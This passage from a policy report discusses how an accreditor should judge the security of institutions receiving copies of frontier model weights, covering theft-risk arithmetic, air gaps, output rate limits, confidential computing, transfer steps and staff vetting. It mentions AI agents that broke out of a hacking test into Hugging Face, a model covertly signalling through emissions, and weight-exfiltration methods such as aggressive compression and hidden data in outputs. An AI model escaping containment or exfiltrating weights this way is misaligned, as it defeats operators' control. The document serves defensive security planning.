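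A copy can also keep its value longer than expected, or become more valuable. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that weights can reveal some of the techniques used to build a model, which a thief could use in later models. They also describe cheap methods of fine-tuning and prompting that make an existing model more capable. An accreditor may therefore have to raise the required security level after the transfer. An institution that only just met the original level will find the new one difficult to reach, so it is worth paying for some extra security at the start.

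If the accreditor concludes that a model needs SL5, it should refuse the copy for now. The applicant could still work on the developer's machines. Those machines don't reach SL5 either, but the developer's copy already exists, and a second copy would create another place the model could be stolen from.

### What developers say about their own security

In February 2025, Google DeepMind's framework added recommended security levels for each of its "critical capability levels", at which a model without further safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm (Google DeepMind, 2025). Nevo, the lead author of RAND's 2024 report, thought developers' commitments were too weak. DeepMind planned only SL2 for a model that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI did not commit to concrete security measures at a comparable threshold for biological and chemical terrorism.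 Nevo was arguing for a large government programme on AI security and had reason to stress the gap, but SL2 by definition does not cover crime syndicates or insiders.

Google has since raised its standard in version 3.1 of the framework, published in April 2026. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a summary on Substack, reports a new "Security Level 2+" for misuse risks. This level adds measures against insiders and well-resourced attackers outside government, roughly the attackers in OC3. Google did not call it SL3, so an accreditor could not assume that the two are equivalent.

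The new version, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), also lets the company accept a lower level of security than the recommended one if it judges that level adequate, for example because it matches what other developers apply to similar models. Google can also find its security acceptable by deciding that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. Google explains that some safeguards do much less for society unless every relevant company adopts them. That is true, but if every developer used the same test, they could all match one another at a level too low to stop any important attacker.

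Anthropic also ties stronger security to capability thresholds, in the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which compares 12 developers' policies. All such documents describe what a company intends, and its actual security may be better or worse. Google, for example, notes that other considerations may lead it to apply stricter measures than its framework specifies. An accreditor that wants to use a developer's security as a benchmark therefore needs inspection results as well as the published framework.

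The EU Code leaves the choice of level to the developer. Each signatory sets a "Security Goal" that names the attackers it intends to stop, which must include insiders and outsiders who do not work for a state. The signatory then applies the measures in an appendix to the Code, or alternatives that achieve the same objectives, and reports to the EU's AI Office how these measures meet the goal. The Code mentions RAND's report as an example of guidance to compare the measures with, but does not require SL3 or any other RAND level. The Code is also voluntary, and *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that developers may show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2026.

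The Code applies to developers, not to institutions that receive weights from them. But signatories promise to protect a model until they publish its weights or securely delete them. On a natural reading, a developer that gives an evaluator a copy remains responsible for protecting that copy. European regulators would then have grounds to ask how the developer chose its recipients.

### Whether matching the developer is enough

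One simple rule is that a recipient must be at least as secure as the developer, because the developer's own defences do not protect a copy held elsewhere. RAND lists additional, less secure copies among its 38 routes to theft. The rule also sounds fair, since it holds both sides to the same standard.

Requiring a recipient only to match the developer's security fails when the developer's own security is too low. Suppose a model warrants SL4 and the developer operates at SL2. A recipient at SL2 would satisfy the rule, and there would then be two inadequately protected copies of the weights. There are reasons to expect this. Nevo argues that a company bears only part of the harm from a theft, and that it falls behind competitors if it alone spends heavily on security. The developer's level thus partly reflects its commercial position, which has no bearing on how secure a recipient should be.

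Accrediting recipients cannot make up for a badly defended developer, because a thief can rob the developer instead. In an invented example, the developer runs a 10% yearly risk of theft and the recipient a 2% risk, so the chance of at least one theft in a year is 11.8%. Cutting the recipient's risk to 0.5% lowers the total to about 10.5%, whereas cutting the developer's risk to 2% instead lowers it to about 4%. A government worried about theft should therefore start with the developer's security. Strict demands on the recipient still matter, because the developer can improve its security next year, but by then a weak recipient's copy may already have been stolen.

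The requirement should therefore be the level the model warrants or the developer's actual level, whichever is higher. An exception makes sense if the developer keeps an old model at SL4 only because it shares a network with newer ones. To apply this rule, the accreditor would have to inspect the developer's security in confidence, because companies have good reason to keep the details of their defences secret.

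A recipient may reach a high security level more easily than the developer can. A developer that sells use of its model over the internet has to keep the model online, which limits how far it can isolate the weights. A laboratory that runs tests only for its own staff can disconnect its machines, so it is reasonable to ask it to exceed the developer's level.

### What each added copy does to the risk

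Even recipients as secure as the developer add to the total risk of theft. If, for illustration, the developer and ten recipients each had an independent 2% risk of theft per year, the chance of at least one theft in a year would be 1 − 0.98<sup>11</sup>, or about 20%. If each recipient's risk were 5% instead, the chance would be 1 − 0.98 × 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 41%.

| Invented case | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
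|---|---|
| Developer alone, at 2% | 2% |
| Developer and two recipients, all at 2% | 6% |
| Developer and ten recipients, all at 2% | 20% |
| Developer at 2%, ten recipients at 5% each | 41% |

Over three years, the risk in the case with ten recipients at 2% reaches about 49%. Nobody knows the real yearly risks. RAND's scores from 1 to 5 are rough expert judgements about single attempts and cannot be converted into percentages.

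The calculation also assumes that thefts are independent, which they would not be if the recipients used the same software or chips, because one hidden flaw could expose all of them. Suppose each copy still has a risk of about 2%, but half of that risk comes from a shared flaw that would expose all 11 copies at once. The chance of at least one theft then falls from 20% to about 11%, because the thefts tend to happen in the same year instead of being spread over several.

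This does not make identical systems safer, because a flaw that exposes 11 institutions is worth far more to an attacker than a flaw that exposes one. Attackers will look harder for it, and the risk to each copy will probably rise above 2%. An accreditor that makes every recipient buy the same approved equipment would create such a target. It would do better to specify what the equipment must achieve and allow different designs, although it would then have more designs to inspect.

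Recipients also differ in their risk of theft. If nine recipients each have a 1% chance of theft, a tenth has a 20% chance, and the developer's is still 2%, the chance of at least one theft is about 28%. Without the weak recipient, it would be about 10%. Average security is therefore a poor measure of a group's risk. The real difference is probably larger, because attackers choose their targets and will concentrate on the weak recipient once they find it. RAND estimates that the most capable countries can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, so they can try several recipients before they succeed.

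The number of people with access matters as well as the number of institutions. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless a company cuts the number of people authorised to access them to the low tens. Others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. If a developer has 30 authorised people and each of ten recipients has eight, the total is 110, although no single institution has more than 30. An accreditor would see this only if it added up the numbers across all holders of the same model.

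### A cap on recipients

These calculations support a strict cap. An accreditor could decide how much total risk it will accept and work out how many copies fit within that limit. If the limit is 5% a year and the developer already accounts for 2%, there is room for one recipient at 2%, or for six at 0.5% each. Better security makes room for more recipients, which gives applicants a reason to exceed the minimum. The percentages would be guesses, so an accreditor should not present the cap as a measurement. But any cap would require it to compare applicants with one another, which is unnecessary if it approves everyone who meets the standard.

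The cap should count every copy issued, including copies that recipients say they have deleted, because they cannot prove the deletion. The count could restart once an open model matches the dangerous capability.

The main argument against a low cap is that it leaves developers unchecked. They have commercial reasons to present their models as safe, and if nobody else holds the weights, outsiders must trust that the model on a developer's servers is the one the developer claims. A single outside holder would not solve this for long. It might come to depend on the developer for money or future models, or lose access for political reasons, as Britain's AI Security Institute did for a time when the White House objected to its early access. With two or more holders, one can repeat another's work and notice if the other has become too lenient.

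This argument is strong, but most of it is about access, which white-box interfaces and embedded evaluators provide without adding a copy. A few shared custodians would be enough for the work that does need copies. With two custodians at the same invented 2%, the yearly chance of a theft is about 6%, compared with 20% for ten separate recipients.

Two custodians seems a reasonable number to start with for a model that warrants SL4, preferably with different funders and under different governments. The drawback is that these custodians would decide which outside researchers get to use the weights, and they might favour their own staff or avoid projects that annoy a developer. An accreditor could make fair access for outsiders a condition of holding the weights. It would also have to monitor how many visitors each custodian admits, because each one adds to the risk of an insider threat.

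## Securing the building, the network and the machines

The most specific public requirements for a custodian that has to withstand state attackers are in the SL5 Task Force's draft standard. Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1, which appears to be the latest, in March 2026. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the group brings together AI laboratories, data-centre operators, chip providers and national security leaders. Senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft, though according to its acknowledgments, contributors do not necessarily endorse it.

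The draft supplements SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls kept by NIST, the US standards agency. It adds to or tightens controls in that catalogue, and covers only those that take years to prepare, such as those for buildings and chips. SL5 also requires many other controls, according to the draft, so an institution would not reach SL5 by meeting the draft alone.

Thiergart and colleagues wrote their SL5 draft for AI laboratories that train models, possibly at several sites. A recipient holds one finished model in one place, so an accreditor would have to adapt the draft. For now, the accreditor should also refuse copies of models that warrant SL5, which makes the draft mainly useful for recipients at SL4. Several of its main controls are already among RAND's SL4 measures, so an accreditor could start from the draft and ask an SL4 applicant to justify omitting any measure.

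### The building

An attacker who can reach the machines, or eavesdrop on them from nearby, does not need to break into the network. The draft therefore borrows from ICD 705, the US intelligence directive on rooms that hold highly sensitive information. The draft divides a site into Red Zones, which contain every machine with a network path to the protected models, and Black Zones, which have no such path.

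The walls, floor and ceiling of a Red Zone form one continuous barrier, soundproofed against eavesdropping. Windows are forbidden unless safety codes require them, and pipes and ducts must not leave gaps in the barrier. People enter through a pair of interlocking doors that prevents anyone from following another person in. Motion sensors cover the interior. Guards must respond to an alarm within five minutes if protected material is in open storage, or within 15 minutes if it is locked in approved containers. A rack of running servers presumably counts as open storage, so a recipient would need guards on or very near the site.

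Computers also give off faint radio signals and disturb the power supply, and a skilled listener can reconstruct data from both. In a Red Zone, the countermeasures, known as TEMPEST, are radio shielding around the room, a power supply that filters out the disturbances, and a ban on wireless devices. The racks that process protected models get a second shield, which weakens signals between 1 kHz and 10 GHz by 100 decibels, to one ten-billionth of their power. Thiergart and colleagues add that the shielding is also needed because an advanced model might deliberately vary the emissions to send messages out.

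Whether the racks need the full 100 decibels is unsettled. A recipient whose machine room is deep inside a guarded site could reasonably argue for less, because an eavesdropper has to get fairly close. That argument would be harder to make for a machine room in a shared office building.

Cables that carry enclave traffic out of a Red Zone must run through hardened conduit with alarms, even if the traffic is encrypted. The usual US rule for secret facilities requires this only for unencrypted traffic. A recipient can avoid the expense by keeping everything in one zone.

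The draft lets an organisation's own chief security officer certify the building, but leaves open whether self-certification gives any real assurance. Self-certification would defeat the purpose of accrediting a recipient, which is to have somebody else check.

### The air gap and the weight enclave

Most thefts of data begin on a machine connected to the internet. The draft therefore calls for an air gap, so that the protected network has no connection to any outside network. The protected network contains a weight enclave, a smaller isolated network limited to the systems that need access to the weights because they run the model, fine-tune it or examine its internals. An intruder who compromised a researcher's workstation would still have to break into the enclave to reach the weights.

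Each enclave occupies a single building. A laboratory may have several enclaves, but it must not link them directly, and any transfer larger than the outbound limit must be moved on encrypted physical media. Other parts of the protected network may span several sites, but every link between sites needs two encryption devices in series from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic.

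Only approved software runs in the enclave. Someone has to test each program and sign it cryptographically, and the machines refuse anything unsigned, including a copying tool that an intruder tries to run. Most interpretability researchers write code interactively, which this rule prohibits inside the enclave. If testing and signing take two days, a method that needs ten revisions involves 20 days of waiting. Researchers can shorten the wait by developing the method on an open-weight model outside the enclave and submitting only the finished program, though some bugs will appear only on the real model. An accreditor should ask an applicant how fast it can review code, because slow review will tempt staff to look for ways around it.

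An air gap can also be breached digitally, and Nevo lists this among the attacks an SL5 facility must expect. Test questions, software updates and results still have to cross the gap, and each transfer can carry an attack. Under the draft, all outside data waits in a physically separate staging area until automated screening clears it, and a person reviews material that the screening flags. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available screening does not stop a sophisticated attacker.

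The draft treats jailbreaks as malicious code to keep out, which does not suit an evaluator that may bring in thousands of them on purpose. The accreditor would have to permit a declared set of jailbreaks. It should also require that they reach only the model under test, and not any AI tool that reviews code or data for the facility, since such a tool might act on them.

The model itself may try to escape. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test of their hacking skills, a kind of test many recipients would want to run. On 16 October 2026 NIST and two other US agencies published ten voluntary practices for incidents of this type. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, operators are advised to expect that agents will often find and exploit misconfigurations, to let agents contact only listed network addresses through a monitored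 gateway, and to watch channels for copying weights especially closely. Version 0.1 of the draft has no measures specific to a misbehaving model, although many defences against spies would hinder one too. It does confine models' research experiments to machines outside the enclave, with limited privileges. A recipient that tests hacking should put the practice targets on those machines too, so that an agent that breaks out of the test is further from the weights and still behind the air gap.

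### How fast data may leave

An intruder who defeats all of these defenses and can read the weights inside the enclave still has to copy them out, and frontier models are large. The draft therefore limits the rate at which data can leave, which slows the theft even if nobody notices it. Hardware enforces the limit so that compromised software cannot raise it.

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits. A thief would need 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours, to copy it over an ordinary office connection of 1 gigabit per second. At 1 megabit per second, copying it would take about 93 days.

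Compression shortens these times. A thief can compress a model further than a company would, because the company needs to run it quickly while the thief can accept a copy that needs repair. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed a small model to little more than one bit per parameter. After some further training, it lost 1.6% in accuracy on a standard knowledge test. They count this as 16-fold compression because they start from two bytes per parameter, but the reduction is about eightfold for the one-byte file in the example. They also suggest that a larger model might shrink to a tenth of a bit per parameter. They base that figure on how closely the compressed numbers matched the originals, and have not demonstrated such a theft.

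| Size of the stolen file | At 1 Gbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s | At 10 kbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| One byte per parameter | 2.2 hours | 93 days | 25 years |
| One bit per parameter | 17 minutes | 12 days | 3.2 years |
| A tenth of a bit per parameter | under 2 minutes | 28 hours | 116 days |

Under the draft, organisations should set their own limit according to the size of the model and the attacker they face, and specific thresholds remain an open question. An accreditor should base the limit on the smallest usable copy a thief could make, not on the size of the file on disk. On that basis, 1 megabit per second is too fast for a trillion-parameter model, because a thief might need less than two weeks to extract a usable copy.

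An evaluator can work with much less outbound bandwidth than a developer. If it runs 10,000 trials that each produce 2,000 tokens of text, at about four bytes per token, the results total 80 megabytes. At 10 kilobits per second, they would leave the enclave in about 18 hours. That speed would be too slow for a developer that serves millions of customers.

Interpretability research is harder to do under an output limit. In the hypothetical model described earlier, the activations from a million tokens filled 3.2 terabytes, more than three times the size of the weights in this example. A limit high enough to let that data out would also let the weights out. The draft acknowledges that its method assumes outputs much smaller than the model, and recommends processing results inside the enclave so that only the necessary information leaves. Interpretability researchers would therefore need their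 analysis software, and enough storage for the activations, inside the enclave too.

Even with a limit on speed, an intruder who waits can take a lot of data, and state intruders are patient enough to wait. At 10 kilobits per second, about 3 × 10<sup>11</sup> bits can leave in a year. That is roughly a third of a copy of a trillion-parameter model at one bit per parameter, or three copies at a tenth of a bit. The accreditor should therefore also cap the total data that may leave over the whole accreditation period, and have someone compare the data that left with the results the researchers reported. Thiergart and colleagues list this kind of accounting among their additional measures.

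An attacker can also steal different parts of the weights through different machines. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) gives the example of 10,000 compromised servers that each leak one ten-thousandth of the weights. An attacker could do the same across several institutions that hold the same model. If ten are compromised and each can send 1 megabit per second, the theft takes about nine days instead of 93. The limit therefore has to apply to the whole enclave rather than to each machine, and the accreditor should add up the limits of all existing holders before setting one for a new holder.

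The same paper proposes monitoring the model's answers for hidden data, since an intruder could encode pieces of the weights in normal-looking text. A monitor can calculate an upper bound on the hidden information by measuring how far the answers deviate from what the model would be expected to produce. This would be easier for a recipient than for a developer because a recipient has far fewer answers to check. The method does not help if the model reveals its weights while behaving as intended.

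These limits do not stop someone from carrying the weights out on a storage device, a case that Brown and colleagues exclude from their calculations. A memory card smaller than a postage stamp can hold a terabyte, so the enclave's machines need blocked ports, and people leaving the Red Zone need to pass a search.

### Confidential computing and its gaps

Accelerators, the chips that do a model's arithmetic, normally depend on a host computer that loads their software and can read their memory. Anyone who takes control of the host can therefore read the weights. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this by giving the processor a protected environment that the host cannot inspect.

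The environment must pass a check called remote attestation before the weights are loaded into it. The chip measures the software it started with and signs the result with a key that the manufacturer built into it. A verifier elsewhere compares this report with a list of approved configurations. NVIDIA describes a system that releases the keys to decrypt a model only after attestation succeeds. Someone who steals the encrypted file, or loads it onto an unapproved machine, gets no key.

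Anthropic and the security company Irregular describe two designs in a joint whitepaper. The accelerator either has its own protected environment or is covered by one that the main processor extends to it. NVIDIA pairs a protected main processor with its Hopper and Blackwell accelerators.

NVIDIA has published a design that uses this technique to run a model on a customer's premises while the model's provider keeps exclusive control of the weights. The customer decides which inputs enter and where the outputs go. A government laboratory could then run secret test questions on its own network without holding weights it can read. For tests that only send questions, an accreditor should therefore consider a sealed copy before it approves a readable one. A sealed copy would not be enough if the laboratory fine-tuned the model on secret records, because the provider would control the keys to a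 copy that might contain state secrets.

The protection a sealed copy gives depends on the hardware. Thiergart and colleagues find that Blackwell relies on the main processor for memory isolation and software checks. They want the accelerator to enforce both itself, because otherwise a flaw in the main processor exposes the weights on the accelerator. Vendors of commercial products also exclude physical attacks from the threats they claim to resist. According to *CloakLM* (2026), somebody with physical access to the device can therefore recover readable weights from the accelerator's memory, even with confidential computing switched on. The paper proposes scattering the weights across memory in a scrambled order to make them harder to reassemble.

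This exclusion is more serious for a recipient than for a customer who rents machines in the cloud, because the recipient's own staff spend the most time near a sealed copy. An accreditor can accept confidential computing as one layer of defense against remote attackers and curious administrators, but not as a substitute for a guarded room.

A compromised host could also steal the weights using only permitted operations. Each operation may be harmless alone, but the host could arrange them in an order that copies the weights out piece by piece. According to Thiergart and colleagues, current accelerators have no mechanism to prevent this. They see promise in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the accelerator's built-in software checks the order of operations. The alternative is to merge operations into larger blocks and verify each block as a whole. An organisation can do this without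 the chip maker's help, though it complicates the work.

Newer hardware may close some of the gaps. VentureBeat compares Blackwell with Nvidia's later Rubin system, which encrypts data across a whole rack. That would help against someone tapping the connections between chips. An accreditor would still need to find out whether the accelerator controls its own memory and what happens if someone opens the device.

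An institution should verify the accelerators' security features rather than rely on the vendor's marketing claims. Under the draft, buyers test a sample of accelerators before accepting delivery. They try to read protected memory from the host, check that the signed reports are valid, and try to load unsigned software. The draft also calls for accelerators to detect tampering, and suggests that they could erase sensitive data in response.

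An attacker may tamper with hardware before it reaches the buyer, and a chip altered during manufacture can defeat every protection that depends on it. The draft calls for an inventory of suppliers, security terms that also bind subcontractors, more than one source for critical parts where the market allows it, and X-ray and electrical inspection of critical components. IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* recommends that the US Department of Commerce map these supply chains and discourage buying the parts from China. A recipient buying one or two servers can't map its suppliers' suppliers or persuade a chip maker to change a design. It could buy through the developer's inspected supply chain, but it would then share any flaw that the developer's inspectors missed.

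### Handing over the weights

The draft covers transfers between a laboratory's own enclaves, but not to another organisation. Its rules on physical media, signing and attestation are enough to assemble a sequence for a recipient:

1. The accelerators in the recipient's enclave produce their signed reports. The developer checks that these match the machines and software the accreditor inspected.
2. The developer selects the version named in the accreditation and embeds a watermark unique to this recipient. It then computes the file's hash.
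3. It encrypts the file with a key it has used for no other copy and writes the result to a drive. A signed record states the version, the hash and the drive's serial number.
4. Two couriers take the drive to the site in a sealed container. The key stays behind, so a thief who robs the couriers gets an unreadable file.
5. Two members of the recipient's staff check the seal, the serial number and the signature before they connect the drive in the staging area.
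6. The developer encrypts the key so that only the approved machines can open it. Because the site has no outside connection, a courier brings the key on a separate device on another day.
7. The machines decrypt the file inside the enclave and compute the hash again. Staff also run a set of prompts and compare the answers with those the developer recorded.
8. Both parties enter the copy in an inventory, and witnesses watch the destruction of the transport drive.

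A watermark is a hidden pattern in the weights. If each recipient's copy of LLaMA had carried a different pattern, investigators might have been able to tell whose copy leaked. Brown and colleagues compared three defences and found watermarking the most promising, because it is cheap and reasonably robust. It does more to deter carelessness by recipients than theft by a foreign state, which may not mind if investigators learn whose copy it stole.

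The watermark also makes it harder to check that the recipient has the same model the developer runs for its customers. It changes some of the weights, so the two copies will have different hashes. The hash in step 7 proves only that the file arrived as the developer sent it. A recipient that wants to find out whether the developer substituted a safer version needs independent evidence. An inspector could take the hash of the model on the developer's servers, then watch the developer add the watermark and prepare the drive.

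The inventory has to cover backups, compressed versions and modified copies as well as the original file. Fine-tuning is the main problem, because the software usually saves the model at intervals in case of a crash. A run that saves a complete copy every hour for a week produces 168 copies. Some fine-tuning methods leave the original weights unchanged and train a small set of additional numbers, which are of little use to a thief without the original. An accreditor could make these methods the default and require a reason for saving a whole modified model. The machines should update the inventory automatically, since people will forget.

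The developer can also issue keys that expire, for example every month, so that the machines must obtain new ones. This gives the accreditor some power to end the use of a sealed copy, but none over a readable copy that somebody has already made. Expiring keys also do not prove that an institution has deleted its copies.

### What a recipient can leave out

The main saving comes from scale, because a recipient may need only a strongroom with a few racks, whereas a developer that trains frontier models has to secure entire data centres. A model with one trillion parameters at one byte each takes up one terabyte. Five accelerators with 200 gigabytes of memory each can hold those weights, and a single server with eight has some room left for the computation. Fine-tuning every parameter takes much more memory, because the machines also store gradients and running averages. At a common rule of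 thumb of 16 bytes per parameter, that is 16 terabytes, or 80 accelerators. Training only a small set of additional parameters requires far fewer accelerators.

| | Developer that trains models | Recipient that only runs tests | Recipient that also fine-tunes or studies internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sites | Possibly several, with double encryption on every link | One | One |
| Incoming data | Huge training sets to screen | Test questions | Test questions and small training sets |
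| Code in the enclave | Changes constantly | Fixed for each series of tests | New programs, each tested and signed |
| Outgoing data | Large and continuous | Text and scores | Text, scores and summaries of activations |
| Availability | Staff depend on it every day | Can stop between tests | Can stop between projects |

A recipient may also need less soundproofing. Thiergart and colleagues let the building rules vary depending on whether an organisation worries mainly about theft of weights and keys or also about sabotage and theft of research methods. An institution that only tests a model has no training methods for an eavesdropper to overhear, but a government laboratory that discusses nuclear weapons in the same room still needs the full soundproofing.

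Researchers at RAND have taken this simplification furthest. In *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, Comer and Young (2026) began with the losses they wanted to prevent, then removed every step and feature that the work did not strictly need. The result was special-purpose machines with fixed software and no networking, which run only intermittently and need few physical supplies and few people on site. They judge that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre has limited upside. RAND's August 2026 design for secure data centres also uses data diodes, which let data pass in only one direction. A recipient could bring questions in through one diode and send answers out through another with a strict limit on speed.

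The purpose of an application therefore matters as much to security as another layer of defence does. An institution that fixes its tests in advance can have the simplest and safest facility, but one that asks for freedom to try new methods needs a facility closer to a developer's, which it may not be able to build at SL4. The accreditor should offer such an applicant a choice between narrowing the work and doing it on the developer's machines.

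### Lead times, costs and NIST's overlays

Chips take the longest. Thiergart and colleagues say security features take years to develop, and buyers must state their needs while the maker is still designing the chip. Suitable buildings also need years of planning. Thiergart and colleagues want laboratories to prepare early enough to switch on SL5 within six months of deciding to. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, without a change of course, SL5 will probably arrive after AI systems that automate AI research.

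RAND is more optimistic about sites that only run a finished model, and believes proven technology is enough to build them today. The two positions are compatible if RAND's design relies mainly on isolation and one-way links for protection, rather than on features that accelerators lack. But RAND recommends detailed design and prototypes as the next step, so an accreditor should not assume that an applicant can order such a site from a contractor.

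The draft gives no cost estimates. The shielded room, the guards and the reviewers who test and sign code would probably cost a recipient more per machine than a developer, because a recipient has fewer machines and these costs do not shrink in proportion. This is a reason, separate from the risk of theft, to prefer a few shared custodians over many small holders. An accreditor could ask the first applicants to disclose what they spent, so that later ones can judge whether to apply.

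Official standards are less advanced than the task force's draft. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) argues that data centres for frontier training are a distinct class of infrastructure because they concentrate so much value, and analyses the gaps in existing standards. NIST has started to fill those gaps with *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft that was open for comment until 25 September. It examines threats to the computing environment but leaves the building, the supply chain and the staff, where a recipient most needs help, to a related project.

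NIST is also writing overlays, which adapt the SP 800-53 catalogue to AI systems. It released a concept paper in August 2025 and an annotated outline for predictive AI, as opposed to systems that generate text or images, in January 2026. On 20 October 2026 it renamed the project to comply with an executive order that replaces "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in government usage. The project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, lists five planned use cases: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and security controls for developers. The page, as updated that day, mentions no finished overlay.

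None of the five overlays covers an institution that holds another organisation's weights, though the one for developers will probably come closest. Since the SL5 draft also builds on the SP 800-53 catalogue, an accreditor could base its own requirements on the catalogue's controls and replace individual controls as NIST completes its overlays. Applicants that already follow the catalogue for other government work would then only have to show that they meet the additional requirements for model weights.

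## Vetting staff and controlling their work

Walls, air gaps and limits on outgoing data keep outsiders away from the weights, but many of the facility's defences do not stop the staff who install the file, maintain the machines and run the tests, because they have passes and passwords. Hurel and colleagues mention a former Google employee whom US prosecutors charged in 2025 with stealing trade secrets about the company's AI data centres. A recipient has to vet its staff, and it needs rules for how they work that limit the damage if the vetting fails.

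### The five sensitivity levels

Thiergart and colleagues' SL5 draft assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on how much access the job gives to the protected models and the systems that guard them. The level applies to the job rather than the person who holds it, and the organisation reviews it every year and whenever the duties change.

| Level | Background checks | Duties the person accepts |
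|---|---|---|
| SenL-1, ordinary company access | Disclosure form and basic checks | Confidentiality; consent to monitoring |
| SenL-2 | Deeper than SenL-1 | As SenL-1 |
| SenL-3 | Deeper than SenL-2 | Also reports foreign contacts and accepts limits on second jobs |
| SenL-4 | Also interviews with the person and with referees | Also gives notice of travel and accepts that some operations need two people |
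| SenL-5, custodians of the weights | Also interviews with the person and with referees | Also follows special rules for custodians and accepts restrictions after leaving |

Staff at every level fill in a private version of the SF-86, the questionnaire that the US government uses for security clearances. The organisation checks the answers against sources that a private employer may lawfully use. It repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5, or sooner if someone moves to a more sensitive post or monitoring turns up a warning sign. Monitoring ranges from periodic criminal-record checks and account audits at the lower levels to intensive observation of custodians' activity on the isolated systems.

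Thiergart and colleagues leave post-employment restrictions to a separate document. A custodian who resigns still knows how the guards, keys and inspections work, so the duty of confidentiality should continue. It would also be reasonable to require former custodians to report approaches from foreign governments for some years after they leave. A ban on joining a competitor is harder to justify. California generally refuses to enforce such bans, and evaluators have so few possible employers that a ban would deter good applicants.

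The draft's entry rules affect a small recipient more than a large developer. The researchers would work in a Red Zone, a hardened area that only SenL-5 staff may enter without an escort. Everyone else, including SenL-4 staff and repair technicians, needs a SenL-5 escort throughout. A recipient with eight researchers must therefore vet them all to the highest level or pay custodians to sit with them.

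Two authorised people must also be present "at all times". If that means around the clock, filling both posts takes 336 hours a week, or ten people working 35 hours each, without allowing for holidays. If it means only while somebody is inside, three or four custodians could cover a 40-hour week and leave the machines running behind a locked door at night. An accreditor should adopt the narrower reading for small recipients and put it in writing, because round-the-clock staffing would give more people access.

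### Why two people are not enough without vetting

The draft requires two people, including at least one SenL-5 custodian, to approve critical operations on the weights. The organisation can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither part works alone.

Suppose, for illustration, that each of ten custodians has an independent 1% chance of being willing to steal the weights. The chance that at least one is willing is about 9.6%, but the chance that at least two are is only about 0.4%. If careless hiring raises the individual chance to 5%, the chance of at least two rises to 8.6%, about twenty times as high. The two-person rule therefore loses much of its value when vetting is poor. IANA's *KSK Personnel Security Policy*, which covers the custodians of the master key that authenticates the internet's domain-name system, likewise warns that neglecting personnel security would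 jeopardise control by several people.

The calculation also assumes that custodians become disloyal independently of one another, but a foreign intelligence service that has recruited one custodian will look for a second. NIST's guidance, which the draft reproduces, suggests rotating the duty so that two conspirators cannot count on being on duty together.

### Private vetting and government clearance

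Thiergart and colleagues consider their scheme the strongest imitation of government clearance that is feasible for private organisations, but they leave open whether it is good enough for SL5. A private employer can call referees and search court records, but it has no access to intelligence files. It could therefore interview an applicant's former supervisor without learning that the supervisor works for a foreign intelligence service.

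The draft mentions obtaining government help through a classified contract, an information-sharing arrangement or a new law, none of which is quick. LawAI's *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025) concludes that US hiring and clearance procedures cannot bring in outside AI experts fast enough for a national security crisis. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which provides one of the more promising mechanisms, excludes for-profit companies, where much of the expertise is. LawAI studied people who join the government temporarily, but slow clearances would also delay a recipient that needs cleared custodians.

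Under the UK government's *Industry Personnel Security Assurance* (2021), assessors examine a company's "aftercare" for employees who need national security vetting, including screening before the vetting, continuing monitoring, and welfare and disciplinary procedures. An accreditor of weight holders could do the same. For example, it could ask what the institution did the last time a cleared employee fell into debt, which would reveal more than a list of valid clearances.

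Government clearance draws on information that private vetting lacks. This matters most against states, which have the resources to place or recruit an insider. Clearance still does not guarantee loyalty. Edward Snowden held a clearance when he copied secret files from the US National Security Agency in 2013. Private vetting is a reasonable requirement for a model that warrants SL3. For SL4, the accreditor should require government clearance for the custodians. Some capable nonprofits could not obtain it and would have to work on the developer's machines.

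People who have lived in several countries are the hardest to check. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled what would count as equivalent screening for non-US citizens. A recipient that excluded all non-citizens would lose many of the best researchers, though export law may impose its own nationality limits. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* recommends that American AI laboratories adapt technology control plans, which companies in other sectors have used for decades to manage foreign employees' access to export-controlled technology.

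Privacy law also restricts monitoring. The draft names California and Illinois as places where the planned monitoring may not be feasible, so an applicant there should get legal advice before promising an accreditor that it will carry out the monitoring.

Where monitoring is lawful, somebody has to interpret the results. The draft calls for an insider-threat team drawn from information security, personnel security, physical security, human resources and the legal department. When warning signs appear, the organisation can suspend a person's access. According to NIST's guidance, trouble at work, such as disgruntled behaviour and conflicts with colleagues, often precedes some types of insider crime. But a scientist who keeps complaining about unsafe tests can also look disgruntled, so the team should have a written rule that a safety complaint never counts as a warning sign.

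### Who answers for the institution

No general standard yet prescribes how an institution that holds another organisation's weights should govern itself, so an accreditor would have to write these rules. It could start by requiring the institution to name one officer who is responsible for its copy of the weights and senior enough to sign for the whole institution. Without such an officer, the head of the laboratory, the computing service and the research office in a university would share responsibility, and each might assume that another was checking the enclave.

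The security chief should be a different person, with the power to stop any work immediately and without asking permission. Both should have to agree before the work restarts. This power is worth little if the chief's budget depends on finishing projects on time. An inspector should therefore ask how often the chief has stopped work and what happened afterwards. If the chief never intervened in two years of dangerous-capability tests, the inspector should find out why.

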